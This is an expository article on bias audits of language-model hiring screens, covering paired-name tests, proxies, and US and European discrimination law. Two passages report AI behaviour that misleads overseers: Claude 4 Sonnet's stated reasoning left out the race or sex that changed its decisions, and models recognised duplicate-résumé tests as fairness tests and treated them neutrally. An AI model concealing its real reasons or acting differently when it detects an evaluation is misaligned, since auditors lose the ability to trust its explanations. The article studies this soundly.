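| Claude 3 Haiku, gender | 28% (women) | 22% (men) | 5.8 | 0.79 |

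Only one of the 27 gaps in Gao and colleagues' study would fail the rule, and only narrowly. Claude 3 Haiku passed so few profiles that a 5.8-point gap against men brought its ratio down to 0.79.

An applicant rejected because of the name on the application loses an interview, regardless of the ratio between groups. In the GPT-3.5-turbo test, this happened to 953 Black-coded profiles and 443 White-coded ones. The difference of 510 measures how far the screen favored White-coded profiles. The total of 1,396 is closer to the number of applications for which the name mattered.

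### Three audits of GPT-3.5, three answers

The finding that GPT-3.5 favored White-coded names and men looks less secure beside two earlier audits of GPT-3.5.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used applications from 801 real candidates for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. It created eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and similar details. A language model then rated each version from 1 to 5. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 made-up résumés from 0 to 100. It assigned names and qualifications at random instead of matching résumés in pairs.

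| Audit of GPT-3.5 | Applications | Output | Groups that did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real applications to teach | Rating from 1 to 5 | Women, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants |
| An and colleagues | Made-up résumés for 20 entry-level jobs | Score from 0 to 100 | Women of both races; Black men did worst |
| Gao and colleagues | Made-up profiles for 6,006 entry-level postings | Yes or no | Men and White applicants |

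The audits used different names and jobs, and may have used different releases of GPT-3.5. Any of these differences could explain part of the disagreement. Because the results differ even in direction, no single audit's result can be described as the bias of GPT-3.5 in general.

An and colleagues' results also show why it matters whether a test separates Black men from Black women. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher, and Black men 0.30 points lower. When men and women are averaged together, Black candidates score only 0.07 points below White candidates, because Black women's high scores offset most of the penalty for Black men. Gao and colleagues report a single race gap for each model, so some of their small gaps could hide the same pattern.

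The pattern may extend beyond GPT-3.5. An and colleagues later extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They report in their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), that all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men lower than White men.

### Scores and yes-or-no answers

A yes-or-no test detects a name effect only when it moves an application across the cutoff. Suppose a name adds two points on a 100-point scale and the cutoff is 70. The result changes only for applications that would score 68 or 69 without the bonus. If 5% of applications are in that range, the gap in pass rates is five percentage points, and if 1% are, it is one point, even though the name adds the same two points in both cases. A test that compares scores would detect the two-point difference wherever the applications fall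 on the scale.

Conversely, a tiny difference in average scores can matter at a cutoff. The score differences An and colleagues found were all under half a point, but GPT-3.5 tended to give scores in multiples of five. With a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of candidates reached, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than comparable White men, and Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely.

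This may help explain why audits of the same model disagree about gender. Gao and colleagues found no gender gap in Gemini 2.5 Flash's yes-or-no answers. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used Japanese résumés and asked for scores, and the same model scored female names higher by 0.31 standard deviations of the within-pair difference. The studies also differed in language and culture, so the output format is only one possible reason. Four of the five models in the 2026 study significantly favored women, and the fifth, Llama 3.3 70B, also favored them, but not significantly.

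Scores can also be nearly neutral. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o's average scores for male and female names differed by no more than 0.1 in any of ten professions, and neither sex consistently scored higher.

### Ranking candidates side by side

Ranking might magnify small preferences. A model that scores two similar candidates separately can give both an 8, but if it has to put one first, a slight preference could decide the order. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that Arabic-sounding and feminine-sounding names had more influence on ranking than on scoring.

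A study of charitable aid found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them in rankings. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) later tested whether this also happened in hiring, using five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They put 12 résumés under 40 names and asked each model for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings of four candidates. They repeated the test with loan applications and emergency patients.

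None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. Hiring ratings were 0.05 points higher for Black-coded names on a five-point scale, too small a difference to remain significant after the correction. In yes-or-no decisions, the racial gap was 0.2 percentage points on an average pass rate of 56%, and the study could have detected a gap of about 0.5 points. For hiring rankings, additional data ruled out a penalty of more than about 0.05 places for Black candidates.

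These are some of the most careful null results in this literature, but they come from only 12 résumés in each field. If few of those résumés were close to a model's cutoff, changing the name could rarely have changed a yes-or-no decision. This may be why Gao and colleagues, who used thousands of different profiles, did find gaps of around one point in several models.

The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their race. Candidates listed first ranked 0.11 places higher on average. This was about twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, but the data were too noisy to establish that the order effect was larger. An employer who lists applicants alphabetically could unknowingly give some of them an advantage.

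Vohra and Ravikiran also found a problem with the simplest kind of ranking test, which lists the same résumé under four names. All five models ranked the four as tied every time, and when asked what the request was for, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. The models did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. Such a test can't reveal a preference, so Vohra and Ravikiran used résumés of different quality in their main ranking test. When the models received one application at a time, as in Gao and colleagues' study, they almost never described the task as a fairness test.

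An earlier study of ranking reported much larger figures. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested models that match documents by similarity, a different kind of system from a chatbot, and measured which résumés ranked highest for a job description. White-associated names did better in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%, according to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. These percentages measure how often one group came out ahead, not by how much. A test in which 51% of the selected résumés had White-associated names would count as much as one in which 90% did, provided both differences were large enough to be counted.

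### Adding realistic context

Most of these audits give the model less information than an employer would. Gao and colleagues' prompt included the company, job title, location and date of each posting, but no description of the work. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that adding details could create gaps where there had been none.

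They began with real information technology résumés, a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, and racial gaps in interview rates were close to zero. They then added a company's name, its location and text from its public careers page. With material from Meta, Mistral Small 24B went from a two-point gap to an 11-point gap in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of six to nine points in the same direction.

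The gaps in those three models disappeared when the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering, and came back when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. Across all the realistic settings, the gaps reached 12 percentage points and always favored Black and female candidates. A 12-point gap would fail the four-fifths rule if the favored group's pass rate was below 60%.

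The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. In one setting, changing the race or sex on the application changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision for 63 résumés, and its written reasoning did not mention either trait in any of those cases. An employer who reads such explanations to check for bias could easily conclude there is none.

### Summaries that change with the name

Some employers use a language model to summarize applications before a person or another model decides on them. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) used four models to generate nearly a million summaries of made-up résumés, varying only the applicant's name. Three sentences of each summary stated facts from the résumé, and the fourth assessed how well the applicant fit the job.

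The factual sentences stayed mostly the same under different names. The assessments varied more, mainly in a small share of extreme cases. Unlike Gao and colleagues, these researchers also ran every version twice under the same name. The wording changed more between names than between two runs with the same name, so noise alone can't explain the differences.

When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, the decisions became less stable, but no group consistently lost out. A test that measures only the gap between groups would miss this instability, just as it would miss the 2,803 changed decisions behind GPT-oss-120b's near-zero gap. A better summary for one applicant does not make up for a worse one for someone else.

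### Do the names signal race or class?

A name can suggest a person's family background as well as race. If an employer or a model associates Lakisha with a poorer background than Emily, a difference in how it treats the two names might reflect a preference about class. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their test can't separate the effects of race and class.

Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing names carefully. Kline, Rose and Walters used distinctive names that were common nationally, and Vohra and Ravikiran found that leaving out any single name hardly changed their results. Researchers can also check whether class explains a gap by testing many names for each race and comparing results within each race. If class caused the gap, names of the same race but different class associations should produce different results.

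Karvonen and Marks tested more directly whether models respond to race. Using a separate set of made-up scenarios, they found the pattern of internal activity that distinguished Black from White applicants in several open models. They then set that pattern to a neutral midpoint while the models read résumés. The racial gaps shrank to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than one. The same change reduced gaps when résumés indicated race through membership in the alumni group of a historically Black college instead of through a name. This is good evidence that the models were responding to race, but it is not conclusive, because names helped to define the pattern, so it might include some information about class.

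The class explanation also fits recent results poorly. If models penalized names that suggest a lower-class background, Black-coded names should have done worse, but in Gao and colleagues' data the later models passed them at equal or higher rates. The models could still be penalizing class if their preference for Black-coded names is larger than these rates show.

Results for names may also not apply to other signals of race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues, with 14.8 million prompts, in which both the size and the direction of measured bias depended on the cue. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which used subtler cultural cues instead of names, Chinese and Caucasian candidates ranked highest, while Indian and Malay candidates tended to rank lowest. So the finding that recent models rarely penalize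 minorities may be specific to Black and White names in the United States. The next section covers the harder question of whether anyone can change an applicant's race and nothing else.

### Made-up applicants and unfinished products

Critics can also object that made-up profiles don't resemble the people who apply. This matters more for the size of a gap than for its existence. If changing only the name reliably changes the result for 24,024 invented profiles, the model responds to names. But the size of the gap depends on how many applications are borderline, and a real applicant pool might have many more of those or hardly any. Gaebler and colleagues avoided most of this problem by starting from real applications. Seven other models they tested also tended to favor women and minority candidates.

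A bigger limitation is that employers don't screen applicants with a bare language model. A vendor's product might remove names before the model sees them, score each skill separately, or use a model the vendor has trained further. Each choice could create or remove a name effect. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) compared six ways of asking four models to evaluate 210 résumés. They found little or no bias by name, including for Indian surnames associated with caste, but the way of asking affected how well the models recognized better qualifications. They argue that an audit should cover the whole system as the employer has set it up, and the conflicting results for GPT-3.5 support this view.

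Tests of bare models are still useful because they identify effects that a vendor should check for. They also cost little and don't require the access that testing a finished product usually does, which only the vendor or employer can give. But they can't establish that a particular employer's screen favors anyone. A headline saying that AI hiring tools prefer Black applicants, or that they prefer White applicants, would go beyond Gao and colleagues' evidence.

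Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily remove a name effect. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI whose recommendations favored some races over others. They followed those recommendations up to 90% of the time.

A product can also pass a paired test because it fails to assess qualifications. For example, a screen that passes everyone produces no discordant pairs. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) examined eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience. A tester should therefore include some pairs that differ in a real qualification. If the screen treats those applications the same too, its equal treatment of different names means little.

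### Why identical applications can't reveal a gap in pass rates

Even a perfect paired test of a finished product would not measure how any differences in qualifications between real groups of applicants affect pass rates, because the test gives both groups the same qualifications.

The gap between groups A and B can be split into two parts:

gap in pass rates = (A's pass rate − the rate B's applicants would have if the screen treated them as A) + (the rate B's applicants would have if treated as A − B's actual pass rate)

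The first part comes from differences between the applications. The second comes from how the screen treats group membership, and a paired test measures only this part. Under Rule 3 in the earlier example, the first part is the 20 points that arise because fewer people in B hold the certificate, and the second is the 10 points lost by certificate holders in B who would have passed in A.

Under Rule 1 the second part is zero, so a paired test would miss the whole gap. Submitting more pairs wouldn't help, because pairing removes the differences between the groups' applications.

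Gaebler and colleagues measured both disparate impact and differential treatment with the same 801 applicants. To measure disparate impact, they had GPT-3.5 rate the real applications and compared the groups' pass rates at different cutoffs. When only the top rating of 5 counted as passing, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. At a cutoff of 4, White applicants passed more often, and at 3 the rates were nearly equal. All of these estimates were imprecise. In the test with altered names, by contrast, the model moderately favored women and minority candidates.

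They then removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex from the real applications and had the model rate them again. The ratios of pass rates hardly changed, so most of the differences must have come from the rest of the application. That probably included relevant experience, and it may have included less obvious signs of race or sex, since a simple statistical model could still predict both quite accurately from the redacted files.

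## Hard cases: features that stand in for race or sex

Removing names and pronouns from an application doesn't remove every sign of race or sex. Suppose a screen has no data on either trait but gives lower scores to applicants from a postcode where most residents are Black. If a tester changes only an applicant's race, the score stays the same, but it rises if the tester also changes the postcode to one where most residents are white. Whether the test finds differential treatment therefore depends on which features the tester holds fixed.

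The postcode is a proxy, a feature that is not itself a protected trait but is correlated with one and can stand in for it. The certificate in the earlier example is also a proxy, because more people in group A hold it. Counting every proxy as a signal of the group would make Rule 1 differential treatment, and the term would then cover almost any gap in pass rates. But if no proxy counted, an employer could reject graduates of women's colleges and say that sex had nothing to do with it.

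### Amazon's résumé scorer

The best-known proxy case in hiring is a tool that Amazon abandoned. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) drew on accounts from five people familiar with the project. A team had been building programs since 2014 that gave job applicants one to five stars. By 2015, Amazon had noticed that the system's ratings of candidates for software and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

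Amazon's recruiting models had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). They marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" or named either of two women's colleges. Páez (2021) recounts in *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination* that Amazon corrected this but could not guarantee that the system wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Bias may not have been the only reason Amazon dropped the tool, because its results were also close to random, according to Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018).

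Suppose a hiring program marks down résumés that contain the word "women's", and an applicant for a programming job lists that she was captain of the women's rugby team. If a tester changes only her first name to a man's, the penalty remains because the word is still there. Changing the team to the men's rugby team as well removes the penalty. The second comparison is better because a man with the same experience would have captained a men's team. The word "women's" has no bearing on programming ability, so marking it down is differential treatment by sex, even though the program has no field for sex.

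The effect on women's overall pass rate could still have been small. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 400 of each would pass without the penalty. The word appears on 100 of the women's résumés, and the penalty cuts the number of those that pass from 40 to 20. Women then pass at 38% and men at 40%, an impact ratio of 0.95, and the gap is small enough to be due to chance. An audit of pass rates would find nothing wrong, even though 20 women failed because of a word that marked them as women.

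### Dialect and the judgments of language models

Dialect is a harder case, because the way people write can matter for a job. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models judge speakers of African American English differently from speakers of standard American English. It adapts a method from linguistics in which listeners judge recordings of the same content in two dialects. One text might begin "I be so happy when I wake up," and its counterpart "I am so happy when I wake up." The models received each text separately, with no mention of race, and predicted what the speaker was like.

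Hofmann and colleagues asked 12 models, the most recent of which was GPT-4, to match 84 occupations to speakers of different dialects. On average, every model was less likely to associate speakers of African American English with a job. The occupations least associated with the dialect, such as professor and economist, required a degree, while those most associated with it included cook, soldier and guard. When asked directly about African Americans, the same models described them much more favorably. Training on human feedback, which developers use partly to reduce offensive output, widened this difference.

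More recent models show the same split. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with yes-or-no questions about short texts. On average, the models called people with Black-coded names hireable 3.1 percentage points more often than people with White-coded names. When the texts differed in dialect instead, the models called the writer hireable 30.5 points less often if the text was in African American English. All 19 models showed both patterns. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors look for most often and left less visible bias alone. That is plausible, but the study did not examine how any developer trained its models.

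The 30.5-point penalty is probably a poor estimate of the effect on real applicants. It comes from 15 pairs of self-introductions that Törnberg wrote to include many features of the dialect, and Hofmann and colleagues found that a higher density of such features produces stronger stereotypes. Most people also write their résumés in standard English. The penalty is more likely to matter when software assesses a chat, a recorded interview or an informal written answer.

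Ranking candidates may make the dialect penalty worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The penalty was larger when a model saw both tweets in a pair together than when it rated each alone, but other versions of Llama, one of the three models, did not consistently show this increase. For names, by contrast, Vohra and Ravikiran found no sizable penalty in rankings.

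A dialect penalty is differential treatment by race if the models are reacting to a sign that the speaker is Black, but it may not be if they mark down all nonstandard English. Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or nonstandard writing could not adequately explain their results. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), a study of how ten models judge people seeking housing, complicates this conclusion. The models penalized Nigerian Pidgin, but in some contexts they favored standard Nigerian English, whose speakers have the same nationality and race. The prestige of a dialect therefore seems to matter separately from race.

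A language screen is also easier to justify for some jobs than for others. An employer hiring a copy editor can reasonably test for standard written English, even if this lowers one group's pass rate. It is much harder to defend a screen that infers lower intelligence from a warehouse worker's grammar, as 16 of the 19 models in Törnberg's study tended to do. Whether such a screen also produces adverse impact depends on how many applicants use the dialect where the software can detect it.

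### How a feature comes to stand in for a group

Sometimes an employer picks a proxy on purpose. Redlining, or denying mortgages by neighborhood, let lenders favor white borrowers without mentioning race. Páez points out that a vendor could likewise hide deliberate discrimination behind lawful labels, even if it had to disclose its data and code. Deliberately using a proxy to discriminate is disparate treatment under US law, as when the manager required an irrelevant certificate to keep out group B.

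A model can also learn a proxy that nobody chose. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B once worked for an employer whose managers rated 60% of A and 40% of B as good. The managers paid no attention to where anyone lived, but most of A lived in the north of the city and most of B in the south:

| Area | Workers from A | Workers from B | Rated good | Share rated good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
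| North | 80 | 20 | 48 + 8 = 56 | 56% |
| South | 20 | 80 | 12 + 32 = 44 | 44% |

A model trained on these ratings and given only the area will score people in the north higher. Within each group, living in the north made no difference to the ratings, so the area helps predict ratings only because it predicts the group. If the screen passes everyone who scores above 50% and new applicants are distributed between the areas in the same way, 80% of A and 20% of B will pass. The screen's impact ratio is then 0.25, compared with 0.67 for the managers' ratings, which shows that a crude proxy can produce a much wider gap than the judgments it came from.

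Other features correlate with race or sex but also matter for the job, like the forklift license in the earlier example. Within each group, the license predicts who can drive a forklift, so the employer has a reason to require it that does not depend on anyone's race or sex.

One way to tell a relevant feature, like the license, from a proxy, like the postcode, is to check whether it still predicts good work among people of the same group. This check needs an unbiased measure of good work. If the managers had also looked down on people from the south, the area would have predicted the ratings they gave within each group and looked relevant. Many features are partly relevant and partly a proxy. An employment gap, for example, may mean that someone's skills are out of date, but gaps are more common among mothers. Without data on job performance, outsiders can't classify the pymetrics game scores.

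### Splitting a gap into direct and systemic parts

Economists usually measure discrimination by comparing people who look the same on paper. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, argue that this leaves out discrimination that has already affected what is on the paper. They define total discrimination as the gap between equally qualified people from different groups, and divide it into two parts:

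total discrimination = direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

Direct discrimination is differential treatment, the part of the gap between groups that a paired test measures. Systemic discrimination is the rest of the gap, which arises through other features, such as test scores or work history, that differ between groups even among equally qualified people.

For Rule 3 in the certificate example, the direct part is the 10 points from unequal treatment of certificate holders, and the systemic part is the 20 points from the certificates themselves. This version asks what would happen if the screen treated B's applicants as it treats A's. An analyst could equally ask what would happen if it treated A's applicants as it treats B's, passing only three-quarters of certificate holders:

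- direct part = 60% × (100% − 75%) = 15 points
- systemic part = (60% − 40%) × 75% = 15 points

Both versions add up to 30, and neither is wrong. The direct part is larger in the second because more people in A hold the certificate and would lose from the harsher rule. Anyone who attributes a share of a gap to direct discrimination should therefore state which version they used.

The 20 points count as discrimination only under some definitions of "equally qualified". Bohren and colleagues say that researchers have to choose this benchmark themselves, and that many do so without saying it:

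| Who counts as equally qualified | Gap between them under Rule 3 | Does the certificate gap count as discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| People with the same certificate status | 25 points among holders, none among others | No |
| People equally able to do the job, if the certificate has nothing to do with ability | 30 points | Yes |
| People equally able to do the job, if only certificate holders can do it | 25 points among those who can | No |
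| All applicants | 30 points | Yes |

An analyst could also choose a benchmark from earlier in people's lives, such as how capable they were before training. Suppose the certificate is a forklift license, and fewer of B's applicants have one because local training centers turned them away. If the analyst compares people who were equally capable before the training, the 20 points would count, even though the employer needs licensed drivers.

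Bohren and colleagues say the benchmark closest to disparate impact law is ability to do the job. Their example is the diploma rule in *Griggs*, which excluded Black workers who could do the job. The law is less demanding than the training-center benchmark, since an employer that really needs the license does not have to make up for what the training centers did. It seems fair to call the result discriminatory in a broad sense, as long as nobody concludes that the employer discriminated.

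Bohren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the systemic part made up most of the gap. Hiring managers rated three sets of résumés. Set A had White-coded names and the work experience that white applicants tended to get in an earlier hiring study. Set B had Black-coded names and the same experience. Set C had Black-coded names and the weaker experience that equally qualified Black applicants tended to get in that study because employers rejected them more often. Managers rated set C about a fifth of a standard deviation below set A, even though the researchers had told them about the earlier discrimination. The difference between A and B was small and not statistically significant. A paired test that changes only names would have compared A with B and missed most of the gap between A and C.

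### Can anyone change race and nothing else?

Both the paired test and the direct part of this calculation assume that an application can keep everything except its race. The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann reject this assumption. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, who disagree with them, set out the argument in steps:

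1. Someone suffers direct racial discrimination only if she gets worse treatment and her race caused it.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is possible, at least in principle, to change it separately from the other features in the model.
3. Race is socially constructed. Names, schools, neighborhoods and jobs are part of what makes someone a member of a race in a given society, so changing them and changing race are not separate acts.
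4. Causal models therefore cannot represent racial discrimination.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, explain it by comparing sex and race with religion. A researcher might try to measure the effect of being Catholic while controlling for belief in the resurrection, attendance at Mass and acceptance of the pope's authority. Individual Catholics may skip Mass, but these beliefs and practices are part of what Catholicism is. Without any of them, it isn't clear what "Catholic" would refer to.

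Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of men and 35% of women got in. The gap disappeared when applicants were compared within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual analysis treats choice of department as separate from sex. They reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means socially, so an analyst who holds department fixed removes some of what the study was about.

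A common reply is that an experiment changes the employer's perception of race, not race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, answer that perceiving someone as Black often includes beliefs about class or criminal record, so a researcher has to decide whether those beliefs are part of the effect or something to control for. They claim that every test of discrimination depends on a theory of what race is and a view of what treatment is fair, and that researchers rarely state either. They do not say that such tests are impossible. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had argued more strongly that calling an act discriminatory already means judging it wrong, so measuring cause and effect cannot alone settle whether an act is discriminatory.

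Other defenders of causal models treat race as a bundle of features and change one of them at a time, or treat a name as a signal that race produces. Mossé and colleagues find problems with both approaches. Changing one feature can alter what the others mean. For example, readers may see a degree from Howard, a historically Black university, differently on Greg's résumé than on Jamal's. And if names, schools and neighborhoods are only signals of race, then race itself is little more than appearance and ancestry, the view Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

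Their own solution treats race as a summary of many specific features, just as "red" summarizes crimson and scarlet. Nobody can make an object red without giving it a particular shade. But if a bird pecks at every shade of red and no shade of blue, it makes sense to say that redness causes the pecking. Race can likewise be a cause if different ways of changing it have about the same effect.

Törnberg's results suggest that different signals of race do not affect language models in the same way. Switching to a Black-coded name slightly raised the hireability ratings, while switching to African American English lowered them a lot. A single number for "the effect of race" on these models would therefore average opposite effects. Mossé and colleagues accept that whether race works as a single cause is largely an empirical question, and here the evidence supports the critics more than the defenders.

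Paired tests are still useful despite this objection. A tester can change the name in a file and leave everything else alone, so the test reliably shows how the software responds to names. If the software rejects Jamal but passes Greg, the only moral assumption needed to object is that a name is no reason to reject someone, which almost nobody disputes. A finding that names make no difference does not rule out a response to other stand-ins for race or sex, such as a dialect, a college or a postcode.

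Judges face the same choice about what to hold fixed. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employer had fired a gay man, and both the majority and the dissenters on the U.S. Supreme Court considered a comparison that changed only his sex. The majority held attraction to men fixed and found sex discrimination, because the employer would have kept a woman attracted to men. The dissenters held same-sex attraction fixed and compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

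### Direct and indirect discrimination in Britain and the EU

British and EU law separate direct from indirect discrimination in a different way from US law, and the difference matters most for proxies that nobody chose. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favorably because of a protected trait, while indirect discrimination is applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Legal Cheek's *Could you be fired by a robot* gives the example of a ban on headgear at work, which applies to everyone but disadvantages Muslim, Jewish and Sikh employees.

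| | United States | Britain and the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Theory about individual treatment | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination |
| Does it require intent? | Yes | No |
| Can the employer justify it? | Not by business necessity | Generally not, with age the main exception |
| Theory about effects on a group | Disparate impact | Indirect discrimination |
| Does it require intent? | No | No |
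| Can the employer justify it? | Yes, if the practice is job-related and necessary | Yes, if the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim |

The 1990 British case *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* shows that direct discrimination can occur without a discriminatory motive. The council let people of state pension age swim for free. The pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The council wanted to help pensioners and had nothing against men, but it lost because its rule used pension age, which itself depended on sex.

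*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2022) argues that some biased algorithms in common use may discriminate directly, and that most lawyers have been wrong to assume that biased algorithms are a matter for indirect discrimination. If direct discrimination does not require intent, it does not matter that nobody told the model to use its criterion. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) develops the argument for EU law, under which a feature that is inextricably linked to a protected trait can count as the trait itself. The employer would then generally be unable to justify using that feature, however well it predicted performance.

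Amazon's tool is a good candidate for this argument. Only some women attend a women's college, but nearly everyone hurt by a penalty on those colleges is a woman. Similarly, EU law treats refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant as direct sex discrimination, although most women are not pregnant. The argument is weaker for a penalty on a postcode or dialect associated with Black people. Many Black people live elsewhere or speak differently, and some people of other races would share the penalty, so a court would be more likely to treat it as indirect discrimination and ask whether the employer could justify it.

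Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, offer a different account of the law, under which most learned proxies would not count as direct discrimination. In their view, direct discrimination requires a decision-maker who regards the protected trait as a reason for treating someone worse. An employer who doesn't know what its model has learned does not do this, and it is doubtful that a model regards anything as a reason. This account fits the ordinary idea that direct discrimination is something a person does, but it is hard to reconcile with the swimming pool case, because the council did not see being a man as a reason to charge anyone.

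A more practical objection is that the line would be hard to apply. Courts would have to decide how close the link between a feature and a trait must be, and many models combine hundreds of features that mean nothing individually. It seems harsh to deny employers the chance to justify a model when they can't tell which side of the line it is on. This objection has little force when the feature is single and readable, such as the word "women's".

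British courts may not have had to choose yet. *Automated management digital discrimination and the Equality Act 2010*, an article on employers' liability, argues that existing law can deal with most discrimination by management software, but notes that no case had directly addressed the question when it was written. The choice could decide the outcome in the earlier example of a language model that takes five points off résumés with names common among Black people. In the United States, the applicant's claim may fail because nobody intended the penalty. In Britain, he would have a strong argument that the employer treated him less favorably because of race, and the employer could not defend itself by showing that the model was otherwise good at picking staff.

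## Why fixing one can leave or create the other

An employer that discovers a five-point penalty on Black applicants' names can delete the names before the model reads the résumés. That ends the penalty, unless the model can infer race from something else on the page. Deleting names does much less to close a gap in pass rates between groups, and some ways of closing such a gap are illegal.

### Hiding names, race and sex

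Hiding a trait from a screen, called blinding, stops the screen from using it directly. The effect on pass rates depends on how the screen was using the trait. In the earlier example, Rule 3 rejected some of group B's certificate holders. If the blinded screen passes everyone with a certificate, it becomes Rule 1, and the impact ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Rule 2 gave extra places to group B, so blinding also turns it into Rule 1 but lowers the ratio from 1.00 to 0.67. In both cases, blinding ends the differential treatment but leaves the gap that comes from the certificate requirement.

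The second case can happen with real software. Most of the recent language models that Gao and colleagues tested passed applicants with Black-coded names slightly more often, so hiding names from those models would slightly lower Black applicants' pass rate.

Blinding also makes gaps harder to find. As Brookings points out, measuring or reducing a gap requires knowing each applicant's group. An employer can keep that information in a separate file that the screen never reads, but applicants may not want to provide it, especially about a disability or their sexual orientation. If the employer never collects it, nobody can calculate the gap, even though it still exists.

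### Separate cutoffs and adjusted scores

The most direct way to equalize pass rates is to compare applicants only with others in their own group. The US Employment Service, a federal agency that referred job seekers to employers, did this with its General Aptitude Test Battery by reporting each person's score as a percentile among Black, Hispanic or other test-takers. Suppose a raw score of 300 beat 80% of Black test-takers and 50% of those in the "other" category. A Black applicant with that raw score would receive an 80, and an applicant in the "other" category would receive a 50. An employer that passed everyone above 75 would pass a quarter of each group, but it would pass the first applicant and reject the second despite their identical raw scores.

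*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) says that a National Academy of Sciences study recommended keeping the practice because minority applicants would otherwise suffer more mistaken rejections. The National Academies report called the method "without question race-conscious" and noted that a former head of civil rights at the Justice Department considered it intentional discrimination.

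The Civil Rights Act of 1991 added Section 703(l) to Title VII, which forbids employers to change scores, set separate cutoffs or otherwise adjust the results of "employment related tests" because of a trait that Title VII covers, such as race or sex. It makes no exception for employers trying to help a disadvantaged group. The same act wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so an employer can be liable for a gap in pass rates between groups even though the law forbids the simplest way to close it, which is to adjust scores by group.

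Section 703(l) may not cover every AI screen. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*, asks whether a machine-learning algorithm is an "employment related test". A scored game looks like one, but a program that sorts résumés is harder to classify. Even if the section doesn't apply, an employer that sets a lower cutoff for one race is deliberately treating individuals differently by race, and Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment covers that.

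### Using group data only in training

Many vendors choose a method between these two. They use race and sex while building a model, then give employers a finished model that receives neither. Raghavan and colleagues describe how this usually works:

1. The vendor collects race and sex for the people in its data.
2. It builds a model and calculates each group's pass rate.
3. If a ratio is too low, it removes features that are correlated with the group and contribute to the gap, and rebuilds the model.
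4. It repeats this until the ratios are acceptable, usually meaning at least 0.8.

Brookings gives the example of a résumé scorer that rewards the word "lacrosse". Playing a team sport may partly indicate how a person works with others, but lacrosse players are often affluent white men. A model that can't use the word might learn to reward "team" or "sport" instead, which could predict performance just as well and apply to more people. If it finds no good substitute, it becomes less accurate.

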